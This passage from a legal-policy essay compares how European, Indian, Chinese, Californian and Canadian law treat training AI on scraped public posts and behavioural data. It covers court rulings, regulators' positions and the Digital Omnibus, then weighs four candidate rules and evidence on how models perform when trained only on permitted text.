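The Court's rule on mixed collections is hard for developers to follow because no filter can find every mention of an illness. The EDPB looks for a solution in *GC and Others* (C-136/17), a 2019 case about search engines. The Court held that the ban on sensitive data applied to a search engine only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". In practice, the operator had to act when somebody asked it to remove a result.

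The EDPB thinks the same reasoning could sometimes help a developer. The scraping must resemble a search engine's activity in relevant ways, and the developer must have collected the sensitive data only incidentally, despite trying to avoid it. Identifying the data in advance must also have been difficult or impossible. The developer must take steps at every stage to stop the data from spreading.

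For the reply about Denise, this would mean filtering out health information before collection and deleting the sentence from the corpus if a later check found it or Denise made a plausible request. The developer would also have to test whether anyone could extract such details from the model, and block them in its answers. This approach gives Denise some protection even though the public-data exception does not apply to her.

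The comparison with search engines is imperfect because a search engine can stop showing a page when someone complains, but developers cannot easily delete data from a trained model, as the EDPB acknowledges. This is presumably why the EDPB asks developers to do more than search engines and to start before anyone complains.

### Objections from campaigners and lawyers

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group in Washington, told the EDPB in October 2026 that the draft is too lenient. It wants the draft to state more firmly when developers cannot legally train on scraped data, which it thinks is "nearly always". This position goes further than the case law, since the Court of Justice accepted in 2024 that a commercial interest can be legitimate. That case concerned a Dutch tennis association that had sold its members' details to sponsors, and the court plainly doubted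 that the sale was necessary.

EPIC has a stronger point about data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information. The draft leaves out brokers who scrape data for others without intending to train a model themselves. The EDPB notes that situations outside the guidelines may still fall under data protection law, and that a developer who reuses a scraped dataset is responsible for that use. But the precautions that protect people most, such as choosing which sites to avoid, come before collection, so a developer who buys a finished dataset can't take them.

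Lawyers who advise companies have nearly the opposite complaint. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) praises the EDPB for admitting that developers may not know what they have collected, that models cannot easily unlearn it, and that some of the legal questions belong partly to other authorities. It objects that the requirements do not always reflect these admissions. For example, developers have a duty to delete sensitive data, but they can only delete what they have found. This is a fair criticism of any rule that demands perfect deletion, but the draft mostly calls for precautions and evidence that they work.

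Some commercial lawyers do not think the draft is a great burden. Slaughter and May's *Caught in the web* (2026) finds it largely consistent with the EDPB's earlier positions and concludes that the GDPR should not be seen as blocking AI development.

### Meta's training on Europeans' posts

A German court had already considered many of these issues in 2025. In 2024 Meta announced plans to train AI on Europeans' public posts, then paused them at the request of the Irish Data Protection Commission, which supervises Meta because its European headquarters are in Dublin. In April 2025 Meta announced that training would begin on 27 May. It planned to use adults' public posts and comments on Facebook and Instagram and their conversations with its chatbot, but not private messages with friends and family. Users could object through a form.

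The consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an urgent order to stop Meta from training AI on public data. The court refused on 23 May 2025. It found that Meta had a legitimate interest in developing AI and could not achieve the same result by less intrusive means, since training needs a great deal of data that nobody can anonymise completely. It thought Meta's interests prevailed because search engines could already find the posts and Meta had said it would remove direct identifiers such as names and e-mail addresses. Users could also stop the use of their posts by objecting or by making them private.

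The court accepted that people who posted publicly before Meta announced its plans in 2024 could not have foreseen the training, but found that this did not outweigh the other considerations. Their main protection was the chance to object, which depended on noticing Meta's notification. Most users in noyb's survey did not remember seeing it.

On sensitive data, the court distinguished between users' public posts about themselves, which it treated as manifestly made public, and their posts about others. For people like Denise, it relied on the same search-engine case as the EDPB and thought the ban would generally take effect once the person asked Meta to remove the data. This is much less protective than the EDPB's draft, in which the EDPB expects a developer to filter the data beforehand and check for it afterwards. People also can't easily request the removal of posts they don't know about.

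The ruling came from urgent proceedings, so the court assessed the law only provisionally and could not ask the Court of Justice for guidance. It does not bind courts in other countries, but it is still important evidence that a European court can approve training on posts without consent. That approval does not clearly extend to behavioural traces, because the court relied on the posts already being public and on users' ability to make them private.

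### What companies have promised regulators

Regulators have also changed companies' plans without going to court. LinkedIn told the Irish regulator in March 2025 that it planned to train generative AI on its European members' data. According to LexisNexis' *Irish DPC prompts LinkedIn to narrow and justify GDPR legitimate interests* (2025), the regulator's involvement led LinkedIn to use less data, explain the training better, add protections for minors and offer an opt-out. The regulator did not formally approve the training, so it could still act later.

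The UK's regulator reached a similar conclusion in December 2024, when it said that legitimate interests was the only legal ground available for training generative AI on scraped data under current practices. It described scraping as invisible processing and warned that developers would struggle to pass the balancing test if people did not know enough to exercise their rights. In October 2026 it set out its expectations of developers and announced commitments from ten of them. Such commitments can change practice much faster than a court case, but they don't help people whose data other developers have scraped.

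Ireland's Data Protection Commission took a clearer position in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* of 4 December 2026. AI agents can connect to a user's e-mail and messaging accounts to find a booking or draft a reply, for example. Several companies, which the regulator did not name, had planned to train models on data extracted from private messages through these connections, but promised not to after discussions with the regulator.

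The Data Protection Commission considers training on private communications a serious intrusion that does not comply with the GDPR. It is particularly concerned about people who write to someone who uses an AI agent. Suppose Denise mentions her operation in an e-mail to her gardener, who has let an agent read all incoming mail. Denise may not know that an agent will read her message. Although the gardener can agree to the agent's help, she can hardly consent for Denise to the message being used for training.

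People write private messages as deliberately as blog posts, but the messages receive some of the strongest protection in Europe because the regulator was concerned with their intended audience. The regulator is still discussing sensitive data with the companies, only some of which have promised not to train on it.

### The Digital Omnibus

The EU may soon change the rules behind all these decisions. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. Its AI Act amendments took effect in July 2026, but the data protection part is still under negotiation. The most disputed clause would state in the GDPR that legitimate interests can be a legal basis for processing personal data for AI. noyb's *AI* (2026), published after the EU's governments agreed on their position in October, calls the clause "digital expropriation" and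 argues that it would let companies use almost any personal data they hold, including chats and social media posts from decades ago.

The Commission called the clause Article 88c. According to the Council of the EU, where member states negotiate, it was meant to clarify when developers may rely on legitimate interests. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that the governments opposed it in April 2026. Accounts of their next draft, dated 21 May, conflict. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) says that the draft deleted the legitimate-interest basis, while Tar and Newman (2026), in *AI systems may rely on ‘legitimate interest,’ EU simplification package draft says*, report new language that supported it. Both could be right if the draft dropped the article but mentioned legitimate interest elsewhere.

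By September the clause was back, as a new Article 88bis in a leaked draft that noyb published. The draft came from Ireland, which was chairing the negotiations. In ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), teachers' unions complained that it had dropped the Commission version's exclusion for children and its safeguards on data minimisation, transparency and the right to object. On 21 October the governments agreed their position, which the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced as a simplification of the rules.

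The agreed text differs somewhat from what critics of the leak feared. Cornelißen summarises it as letting companies process personal data on the basis of legitimate interests when they develop or operate an AI system or model. The table compares it with current law and the Commission's proposal.

| Issue | Current GDPR | Commission's proposal | Governments' position, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
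| Legitimate interests for AI | Possible, but the text does not mention AI | Named in the text | Named in the text |
| Balancing test | Required | Required | Still part of the ground the text refers to |
| Right to object | For reasons relating to the person's situation | Unconditional | The existing right, restated |
| Leftover sensitive data | Banned without an exception; regulators cite the search-engine case | New exception with safeguards | Narrow exception for incidental data |

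noyb reads the clause as an automatic assumption that a company's interest in AI outweighs people's rights. On Cornelißen's account that goes too far, because the text refers to the existing ground, and the balancing test is part of that ground. Rudl, a journalist at the German news site netzpolitik.org, likewise reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) that Article 6 would remain the legal basis. A court could therefore still rule against a company that trained on private messages.

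ETUCE, which represents teachers' unions, makes a more careful version of the objection. It accepts that the special protection for children in the balancing test would formally remain. But it fears that naming AI development as a legitimate interest would suggest that lawmakers consider it especially valuable, and so favour companies in every case. This risk seems realistic, because a judge weighing the gardener's expectations against a developer's interest would find the developer's interest mentioned by name in the law.

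noyb is also right that the safeguards add little. The governments' text refers to the right to object and to companies' general duty to protect data, and both already apply. The Commission had proposed more. As William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Key GDPR Proposals* (2025) explains, people would have had an unconditional right to object, so the gardener could have refused without giving a reason. For someone whose old posts are about to enter a corpus, losing that right may matter more than the new clause itself.

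Supporters argue that the clause would mostly confirm what the law already allows. *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, supports confirming that consent is not the only legal basis for large-scale training. It says that legal uncertainty has held back European developers, and that people and developers sometimes want the same thing, such as less biased models or models that cover more languages. Industry groups make a broader argument about competitiveness in IVSZ's *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026).

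The argument from uncertainty has some force, since the Cologne ruling was provisional and the EDPB's guidelines are only a draft. But Roccia points out in *A view from Brussels* that practitioners were already reasonably confident they could rely on legitimate interests, and that the negotiations have made them less certain. On competitiveness, noyb replies that the clause would mainly benefit large American companies, because few European firms have as much data or money. It would certainly be worth most to companies with long records of their users' behaviour, which scrapers cannot copy.

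For sensitive data, such as medical histories, the governments' text resembles the EDPB's approach. According to Cornelißen, a company could not collect such data intentionally. If it still found some in its training data, it would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers and away from third parties. This would give developers a firmer legal footing than relying on a comparison with search engines.

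The governments also want to keep the consent rule for reading a user's device but add more exceptions, which would affect behavioural traces. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, reports that sites could measure some kinds of advertising without consent and would have to wait four months after a refusal before asking again. A site could also count its own visitors without asking, but Cornelißen notes that it could not use those records for any other purpose. That condition would appear to rule out training a recommender on them.

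A new Article 25a could matter more. It deals with pseudonymised data, in which a company has replaced names with codes. If another company received such data and could not identify the people in it, the data would not count as personal data for that company. The GDPR might then not apply at all to a developer who bought a coded browsing log. Narayanan and Shmatikov showed with the Netflix ratings how few outside facts can identify someone in such records, so the article's effect would depend heavily on how regulators judged whether the developer could identify people. The governments want the EDPB to explain how companies should apply pseudonymisation techniques.

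None of this is law yet. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the governments' position, according to Rudl, although noyb says that Germany supported the AI clause. These accounts may differ because Germany's reported objections were mainly about other parts of the package. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) found the political groups in the European Parliament still far apart in early October. On 19 November, a broad coalition urged lawmakers not to sacrifice citizens' rights for simplification (LDH, *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*, 2026). Parliament expects to agree its position in February 2027 and must then negotiate a final text with the governments and the Commission.

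## Laws that exempt data people published themselves

In Europe, a developer still has to justify training on a post that its author deliberately made public. India, China and California, by contrast, each have a statutory exemption for personal data that is already public. The exemptions differ on who must have published the data and how much protection the person loses.

| | India | China | California |
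|---|---|---|---|
| Must the person have published the data? | Yes, unless the law required someone else to | No, any lawful publication will do | No, other public sources also count |
| Does a restricted audience defeat the exemption? | Probably, but the Act does not define "publicly available" | Usually, because the expected audience matters | Usually, but a developer's reasonable mistake may be excused |
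| Can the person object later? | Not under the Act | Yes, by clearly refusing | Not under the privacy law |
| When does it apply? | From May 2027, on the timetable set in 2025 | Since November 2021 | In its present form since January 2023 |

### India's blogger

Section 3(c) of India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 excludes personal data that the person it describes has "made or caused to be made publicly available". It also excludes data that somebody else had a legal duty to publish, such as an entry in a public register. In the Act's own example, X makes her personal data public on social media while blogging her views, and the Act does not apply to that data.

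X has not consented, but the Act does not require a developer to get her consent, notify her or weigh her interests against its own. She also cannot use the Act's right to erasure, which does not cover excluded data. The European test of "manifestly made public" lifts only the extra ban on processing sensitive data, whereas an Indian blogger who writes about her depression loses all of the Act's protection for what she wrote.

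India's law is much stricter about behavioural traces than about data people published themselves. A company that wants to train on a click log generally needs consent or one of a short list of "legitimate uses", which does not include a general interest in developing products. The Act also exempts research and statistics that do not lead to decisions about particular people, and a developer might argue that training qualifies. Otherwise, the law comes close to requiring permission for passive footprints but not for active ones.

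Even so, the exemption does not cover everything a scraper can reach. Denise's hospital stay remains protected because another forum member disclosed it. A developer could claim the exemption for the gardener's own words but not for the reply beneath them.

The Indian government has not always described the exemption this way. Law School Policy Review (2026) reports that in August 2024 a minister told the upper house of parliament that scraping public user data remained subject to the Act's consent and transparency duties. That is hard to reconcile with section 3(c), unless the minister meant data that other people had posted. A company could reasonably rely on the words of the Act, but would take a risk with any page that mentions several people.

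Critics at the NALSAR Tech Law Forum argue that the exemption is vague and unconstitutional. They rely on *Puttaswamy*, the 2017 case in which India's Supreme Court recognised privacy as a fundamental right, and object that a law meant to protect privacy allows people to forfeit it. The complaint about vagueness is sound because the Act does not explain, for example, whether data is still "publicly available" after its author has deleted it. The constitutional argument is harder to make because section 3(c) does not itself collect anyone's data. A challenger would have to persuade a court that the state must protect people from private companies even when people published their data themselves.

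No Indian court or regulator has had the chance to apply the exemption to AI training, because the exemption is not yet in force. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act allows the government to start different provisions on different dates. In November 2025, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issued *The Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* with a timetable that postponed section 3, which contains the exemption, and most of companies' duties for 18 months. Until then, rules from 2011 apply, and they also exclude freely available information from their category of sensitive data.

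### China's reasonable scope

China's Personal Information Protection Law covers published data but relaxes its consent requirement. Article 13 lets a company process information that people have disclosed themselves, or that someone else has lawfully disclosed, if the processing stays within a reasonable scope. Article 27 lets the person clearly refuse, and requires the company to get consent if the processing would have a major effect on the person's rights and interests.

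Article 7 of China's 2023 rules for generative AI allows training on personal information with consent or in other circumstances that the law provides for, so the exemption in Article 13 of the Personal Information Protection Law can still apply. Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* describes Article 7 more strictly, as requiring consent whenever training data includes personal information.

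China's highest court addressed AI training directly on 7 September 2026. Article 6 of its guidance, which appears in the Supreme People's Court's *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026), tells judges that training on published personal information within a reasonable scope generally does not infringe a person's rights unless the person has clearly refused. To decide whether the scope is reasonable, judges should consider:

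- whether the model's purpose and functions make the processing necessary and appropriate;
- what type of information it is, how sensitive it is and how the training might affect the person;
- the setting in which the person disclosed it and the uses they could reasonably have expected.

Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that the guidance directs courts in applying existing statutes and carries considerable practical authority, though it does not create new law. The People's Court Daily's *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026) reports that judges had found "reasonable scope" hard to apply, and that a member of the committee reviewing the draft wanted clearer rules to make companies and courts more careful with personal information.

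In an accompanying explanation, the court said, as an example, that a platform may exceed the reasonable scope if it tells users their posts will not be used to train AI and then trains on them anyway. You Yunting, a Chinese intellectual property lawyer, infers that training would be within the scope if the platform had told users about it. This is plausible for ordinary posts, but the court listed several factors, so notice alone may not be enough.

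Photographs of faces are a harder case. Chinese law treats biometric information as sensitive and requires separate consent to process it, so agreeing to a whole privacy policy is not enough. You describes two ways to apply this rule to training. Under the first, any photo of a face needs separate consent. Under the second, an ordinary snapshot becomes sensitive only when a developer uses it to identify someone or in a way that could harm their dignity. He thinks the court prefers the second reading but could not say so openly, because a guidance document cannot override a statute.

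You also doubts that developers can keep the two uses apart. A model that has learnt general facial features from named photos may be able to produce new pictures of the people in them. He mentions a Chinese video generator that depicted Hollywood stars on the day it launched but stopped the next day, after film companies complained. The company had evidently changed what the model would show people, but such a quick change is unlikely to have removed what the model had learnt.

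Other parts of the guidance limit what people can do with published data. Under Article 4, a company that trains on someone's voice without consent and generates a recognisable imitation may be liable to that person. Article 5 covers anyone who uses AI to pry into a particular person's life by analysing their public accounts and uncovering private information. It could apply to a stalker who has a chatbot work out a woman's address from her posts, even if she wrote all of them for the public. This addresses the danger of AI inferring private facts more directly than a rule about which posts may be used for training.

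The gardener has a right to refuse, which India's exemption does not give her, but Article 6 does not explain how to use it. She could write to a developer she knew by name, but it is less certain that a sentence on her profile would count as a refusal to every scraper. Wang (2026), in *Legal use of publicly available personal data in machine learning*, favours open use of published data but finds that unclear limits on scraping make the data hard to use lawfully.

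### California's definition

The California Consumer Privacy Act gives residents rights over their "personal information" and then leaves publicly available information out of the definition. Information can qualify in three ways:

1. It lawfully comes from government records.
2. The business reasonably believes that the person, or widely distributed media, lawfully made it available to the general public.
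3. Someone to whom the person disclosed it has made it available, and the person had not restricted it to a specific audience.

If Denise told a neighbour about her hospital stay without asking him to keep it to himself, and he mentioned it on the forum, a developer might use the third route to argue that the information was publicly available under California law, although Indian law would still protect it. The argument would largely depend on whether an ordinary conversation already restricts information to a specific audience, which the California statute does not settle.

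The definition does not cover biometric information that a business collects without the person's knowledge. A company that scrapes photos to build a face search tool therefore cannot rely on the definition, but a company that trains an image generator without trying to identify anyone probably can.

Californians lose less through the exemption than Indians do, because California's privacy law does not generally require consent. It mainly lets people see their data, have it deleted and stop companies from selling it. The right to deletion applies to data that a business collected from the person, so even without the exemption it may not cover data scraped from another website. Clicks count as personal information, but a company can often train on its own users' clicks if it tells them and the use is proportionate and consistent with what users could expect.

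Since 2025, the forms of personal information listed in the law have included AI systems that can output it. A model that can output someone's private address may therefore contain personal information, while one that outputs only what she published may not. A separate law, in effect since January 2026, uses the same definition and requires developers of generative AI to disclose whether their training data includes personal information. Many people who post publicly would be surprised that a developer who trained entirely on public posts could answer no.

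California's regulators do not appear to have published a decision applying the exemption to AI training. Courts seldom get to rule on the question, because the privacy act lets individuals sue only over certain data breaches.

### Clearview in Canada

Canadian law also exempts publicly available information, but the dispute over Clearview AI has shown how narrow the exemption can be. Clearview copies photos from websites and converts each face into a set of numbers. When a police officer uploads a picture of an unknown person, the system compares the numbers and returns similar faces with links to their source pages.

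A joint investigation by Canada's federal privacy commissioner and those of Quebec, Alberta and British Columbia found in 2021 that Clearview had needed people's consent. Regulations under the privacy laws gave magazines, books and newspapers as examples of public sources. The commissioners did not think social media counted as a public source, partly because people can change or delete what is on their profiles. They also found that Clearview had no reasonable purpose, because it was subjecting people suspected of nothing to mass identification. According to Gowling WLG, the three provincial commissioners ordered the company to stop offering its service in their provinces, stop collecting facial data and delete what it held. The federal commissioner could only make recommendations.

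Clearview challenged the orders in court. It argued that a company based in the United States was outside the provinces' authority and that photos anyone could open were publicly available. In Alberta, it also argued that a law requiring consent to collect such photos violated its freedom of expression under Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms.

### Scraping as expression

The free expression argument is that a search tool's results convey information to the user, and nobody can compile them without first collecting the pages. A rule that forbids the collection therefore also prevents the expression. According to Dentons, the Alberta court accepted that the Charter may protect scraping when it is part of a process that conveys meaning.

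Canadian governments can still limit expression if they have a good enough reason and restrict no more than they need to. Alberta's reason was to give people control over their personal information. The regulator could point out that someone who posts a photo for friends and strangers to look at has not agreed to let police use it to identify suspects, and that a privacy law with an exception for everything visible online would give her no say in that use.

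On 8 May 2025, Justice Colin Feasby ruled that the law applied to Clearview and, as Mondaq reports, that the commissioner had read the exception reasonably. But he held that the consent requirement and the narrow exception together restricted too much expression, because they also applied to ordinary search engines, which cannot practically get consent from everyone whose name appears on a web page. Sookman (2025) concludes that the court considers search engines free to use what people have made public about themselves.

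The judge therefore removed the restrictive wording. Blakes explains that Alberta's exception now covers information that people publish online, including on social media, without using privacy settings. This makes it close to a rule for active footprints that anyone can see.

Clearview still lost because Alberta law requires a company to have a reasonable purpose even when it does not need consent, and the judge upheld the commissioner's finding that Clearview had none. Torys' *Clearview in the Alberta courts* (2025) says in a headline that mass scraping for facial recognition is "still not on the table". The Alberta OIPC, the provincial regulator, lists an appeal for 9 October 2026, with no decision recorded.

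British Columbia's courts have kept the narrower exception. On 18 February 2026 the province's Court of Appeal dismissed Clearview's appeal, according to Deeth Williams Wall. The judges found the commissioner's decision that the scraped photos were not legally "publicly available" to be reasonable. In the Alberta ruling, Justice Feasby also thought the narrow reading was reasonable but objected to the rule that resulted from it, so the two rulings conflict less than they seem to.

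The American Civil Liberties Union sued Clearview in Illinois, where companies need consent to take a person's faceprint. In 2021 a judge accepted that Clearview's work had some protection as speech but let the case proceed, because the state could regulate how a company took faceprints without censoring what it said.

None of these rulings was about training a language model, but Scassa's *New Clearview AI Decision has Implications for OpenAI Investigation* connects the Alberta case to a ChatGPT inquiry that Canadian regulators opened in 2023. A chatbot's answers convey meaning at least as clearly as a list of search results, so OpenAI could make much the same argument as Clearview. OpenAI would also find it easier to show a reasonable purpose, since it does not need to identify the people whose posts it trains on.

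If someone changes her mind about publishing a page, deleting it removes it from search results but not from a model already trained on it. The comparison with search engines therefore helps developers less in such cases, and a court that wanted to protect search engines would have a good reason to exempt them without exempting developers.

### One photo under five laws

Suppose the gardener has a profile photo that anyone can see. A stranger copies it to his blog, and a developer scrapes the blog to train an image generator that is not meant to identify anyone. The table shows the likely result under each law, and how it would change if she had shown the photo only to friends and one of them had passed it on. The results for India assume that section 3 is in force.

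| Law | She had made the photo public | She had shown it only to friends |
|---|---|---|
| India | Probably outside the Act | Inside the Act, so the developer generally needs consent |
| China | Allowed within a reasonable scope unless she refuses, but her face may require separate consent | Probably not allowed without consent |
| California | Not personal information | Personal information, unless the developer reasonably believed it was public |
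| Alberta | No consent needed if the purpose is reasonable | Consent needed |
| British Columbia | Consent needed, on the regulator's reading | Consent needed |

In Europe, the developer would have to weigh her interests against its own in both cases.

Under Indian law, the first case depends on whether the exemption covers the photo itself or only the copy she published. Section 3(c) exempts personal data that the person made public, and the photo is the same data wherever it appears, so the exemption probably still applies to the copy on the stranger's blog. If the stranger added a caption giving her home address, which she had never published, the address would remain protected.

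The developer sees the same blog page in both cases. California's law makes some allowance for this because its exemption takes into account what the business reasonably believed. India's exemption depends on what she actually did, so a developer could break the law there without any sign of it on the page.

She might also delete her original after the stranger copied it. In China she could still refuse, and a developer who knew of her refusal could no longer rely on the exemption for published data. But she would first have to learn that the blog existed and that someone had scraped it.

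## Rules that could govern training data instead

Under the laws of India, China and California, much depends on whether personal data is public. A rule for training data could instead depend on permission, on the setting in which someone shared the data, or on the harm that training might do. Four candidates cover most of the proposals:

1. Free-posts rule: a developer may train on anything that someone deliberately posted or shared, but needs the user's opt-in for behavioural traces.
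2. Opt-in rule: a developer needs an opt-in for both, from the person who shared the post or the user whose activity the trace records.
3. Context rule: a developer may train on data only if the training fits the audience and purpose for which the person shared it or the service recorded it.
4. Risk rule: it does not matter how the data arose. A developer leaves out data that is sensitive or could seriously harm someone if a model revealed it. It may train on the rest if it removes identifying details, tests the model for memorisation and lets people opt out beforehand.

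India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act comes closest to the free-posts rule, although it exempts only what people have made public about themselves. Meta's European policy is similar, but it covers only public posts and lets people opt out (Kobie, *Meta just revived plans to train AI models with European user data*).

The opt-in rule has several supporters. Foo (2025), in *Advocacy group threatens Meta with injunction over use of EU data*, reports that noyb suggested Meta ask its users to opt in. German consumer associations took the same position, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024) recommends opt-in as the standard for messaging services that want to train on their users' data. All of these proposals concern companies that can ask their own users for consent.

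The context rule applies Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (Smith, Deng and colleagues, 2025) includes a practical version in its checklist for developers, who specify whether their intended use of the data is compatible with the conditions under which they obtained it. For example, data obtained for research should stay in research.

The nearest equivalents of the risk rule are the EDPB's example of a developer whose interests may generally prevail and the arrangement that the Cologne court accepted. The law firm Freshfields (2025) found the court's ruling convincing. Both still depend partly on the data's origin, since they cover only content that is already public.

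### Seven cases under four rules

The table shows whether a developer could train on each of the seven cases introduced at the start. Every "yes" under the risk rule applies only if the developer has taken the precautions and the person has not opted out.

| Case | Free-posts rule | Opt-in rule | Context rule | Risk rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public blog post | Yes | Ask the blogger | Usually, if it was written for general readers | Yes, unless it reveals something sensitive |
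| Friends-only post | Yes | Ask the author | No | Yes, if the content is harmless |
| Location data inside an uploaded photo | Ask, unless the person added it by hand | Ask | No, unless the person shared it for a map and the model is about places | Yes for a landmark, no for a home |
| Browsing log | Ask | Ask | Yes for the site's own recommendations, no for most other uses | Only parts that neither identify anyone nor suggest anything sensitive |
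| A "like" | Yes for the visible like; ask for its timing and device | Ask | Yes for the site's own recommendations, no for guessing someone's politics | Yes, unless the likes together suggest something sensitive |
| A friend's photo of you | Yes | Ask the friend | Usually not | Yes, if your face is blurred |
| Chatbot prompt | Yes | Ask | Doubtful | Yes, if it contains nothing sensitive |

Only the opt-in rule keeps an ordinary public blog post out of training until its author agrees. The other three rules allow training on it for different reasons, so their results differ if the post is about the author's illness. The free-posts rule still allows training because she published the post herself. The risk rule forbids it because the post discloses her illness. Under the context rule, the answer depends on whether she was writing for the public or for other patients.

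The free-posts rule is least plausible for friends-only posts and chatbot prompts, which it allows as training data because somebody typed them on purpose. Its supporters could limit it to posts that anyone can see, as India does. That would solve the problem, but the rule would then depend in large part on who can see a post, not only on whether someone posted it deliberately.

The risk rule has a similar weakness. It would allow training on a friends-only post containing a recipe, because nobody could be harmed if a model repeated it. The person who posted it might still object, because they chose to keep strangers out. The context rule respects that choice, but it is less clear about prompts. A user sends a prompt to get an answer, and improving the same chatbot is closer to that purpose than selling the conversation to another developer. Most people in Tran and colleagues' experiment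 would probably have rejected both uses.

The free-posts rule and the risk rule treat location data almost the same way, except when someone has placed a photo on a map by hand. The free-posts rule treats that as permission. The risk rule would keep the coordinates of the Colosseum but delete those of a house, even if the same person had added both by hand.

For browsing logs and likes, the rules differ mainly on whether a company may train a recommender on its own users' activity. The context rule allows this without asking users, because shoppers can expect a site's suggestions to reflect what people do there. The opt-in rule requires each user to agree first. The risk rule allows some of it, but a developer cannot judge the risk of each like separately, because Kosinski and colleagues could predict sexual orientation from likes with no obvious connection to it.

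The opt-in rule has a gap, because your friend decides whether the friend's photo of you can be used. Meta's opt-out has the same gap. According to the Hamburg data protection authority's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025), an objection does not cover photos of you on other people's accounts, so you have to ask them to object too or to delete the picture. Requiring everyone in a photo to opt in would close the gap, but it would also let one passer-by keep a picture of a street market out of every corpus. Blurring faces protects you without anyone having to find you, but how well it protects you depends on how well the software works.

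### What a developer would have to know

To follow the free-posts rule, a developer has to know how each piece of data was produced, which the file often does not show. Under the opt-in rule, the developer doesn't need to know this, but must identify the right person, reach them and keep a record of their answer. Meta could do this with a message in its app, but a scraper's operator would have to find "ruth_grows_1958", who may have stopped using the forum years ago. *The German Commons* (2025), which describes a collection of openly licensed German text, calls obtaining consent from original authors "infeasible at web scale".

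Applying the context rule requires knowing who a post was meant for and what the model will be used for. A platform knows who could see each post, but a scraper has to guess from the page. Both have trouble specifying the model's purpose, because a general chatbot may help one person choose tomatoes and another draft a lawsuit. A developer could fairly say that some of these uses fit the post's context, but it cannot train the model on the post for those uses alone.

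The risk rule depends on the content of the data and the behaviour of the model, both of which the developer can examine. The developer's filters will miss things, as existing tools for finding personal details do, but the developer can measure some of the errors by checking a sample by hand. The developer can also test whether the model repeats its training data, but must still match each opt-out to the right data, including copies on other sites.

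### What models lose without the excluded text

If a rule excludes text that would make models much better, some of the harm falls on people who use AI. The clearest evidence on this comes from openly licensed text. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) gathered eight terabytes of text from 30 sources, all in the public domain or under licences that let anyone use, change and share it for any purpose. They trained two 7-billion-parameter language models on it, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion.

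The table compares the larger run with three models of the same size, trained on the same number of tokens, whose data included unlicensed text. The scores are percentages from the model's own web page, *Comma v0.1-2T*. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose a sensible continuation of an everyday scene.

| Model | HellaSwag | Average of nine tests without coding | Average of all eleven tests |
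|---|---|---|---|
| Comma v0.1-2T (permitted text) | 64.4 | 60.6 | 57.4 |
| Llama 2 | 76.2 | 62.1 | 55.8 |
| DeepSeekLLM | 74.1 | 62.2 | 58.8 |
| OLMo Twin | 73.4 | 58.0 | 51.6 |

Comma is competitive overall, but its lead over Llama 2 comes from the two coding tests, where it benefits from the large amount of openly licensed software. Its HellaSwag score is probably low because its training data covers personal blogs, tutorials, hobbies and sports poorly, and research cited by Kandpal and colleagues shows that the test depends heavily on them. A model trained on permitted text therefore learns a lot from patents and research papers but little from people like the gardener.

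The rival models were also old by 2025. Qwen3 8B, a newer model trained on 36 trillion tokens, did better on most of the tests. Kandpal and colleagues had too little permitted text to match that amount, and they had to repeat some sources up to 16 times to reach even 2 trillion tokens. The shortage of permitted text may therefore matter more than its quality.

Later projects have narrowed the gap at small sizes. In *MixtureVitae*, Nguyen, May and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, changing only the collection of training data. Their collection clearly beat other permissively licensed ones and came close to some of the best unlicensed ones, though the very best still led. But it includes rephrased web pages and text written by other AI models, so it is weaker evidence of what authors had permitted. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) describes a model with 1.8 billion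 parameters, trained only on Common Pile text, that outperformed the other open models of its size in the paper's tests.

Honouring opt-outs reduces a model's performance much less than using only licensed text. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, removed every website whose robots.txt file barred AI crawlers in January 2025, which took 8% of the tokens out of a widely used corpus. They then trained identical models with 1.5 billion parameters on the full and reduced versions. On ten tests of general knowledge, the model trained on the full corpus averaged 42.5% and the other 42.8%, practically the same. Removing 1,158 news publishers as well made almost no difference. The models lost some medical knowledge when large health publishers were missing. Fan and colleagues did not test larger models.

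A much larger example is Apertus, a family of models from Swiss public institutions. Its developers also removed personal details and trained the models not to repeat text word for word, so in practice the project is close to the risk rule. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 70-billion-parameter version averaged 47.3% on tests of factual knowledge. Other fully open models, whose developers publish their data and methods, averaged 46.6% to 51.5%, while Qwen3.5, whose developers do not publish their data, averaged 67.7%. The opt-outs are unlikely to explain most of the gap with Qwen3.5, because the other fully open models trail it by similar margins. Differences in funding, computing power and training methods probably matter too.

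None of these experiments tested an opt-in rule. Kandpal and colleagues acknowledge that someone who chose an open licence may not have considered AI training. Dataset makers also disagree about which licences allow AI training. The Common Pile includes text under "share-alike" licences, which require adaptations to carry the same licence. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) excludes such text because a trained model might count as an adaptation. A collection from authors who each agreed to training could be far smaller than the Common Pile, or it could include blogs and forums that the Common Pile lacks.

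### How many people agree or refuse

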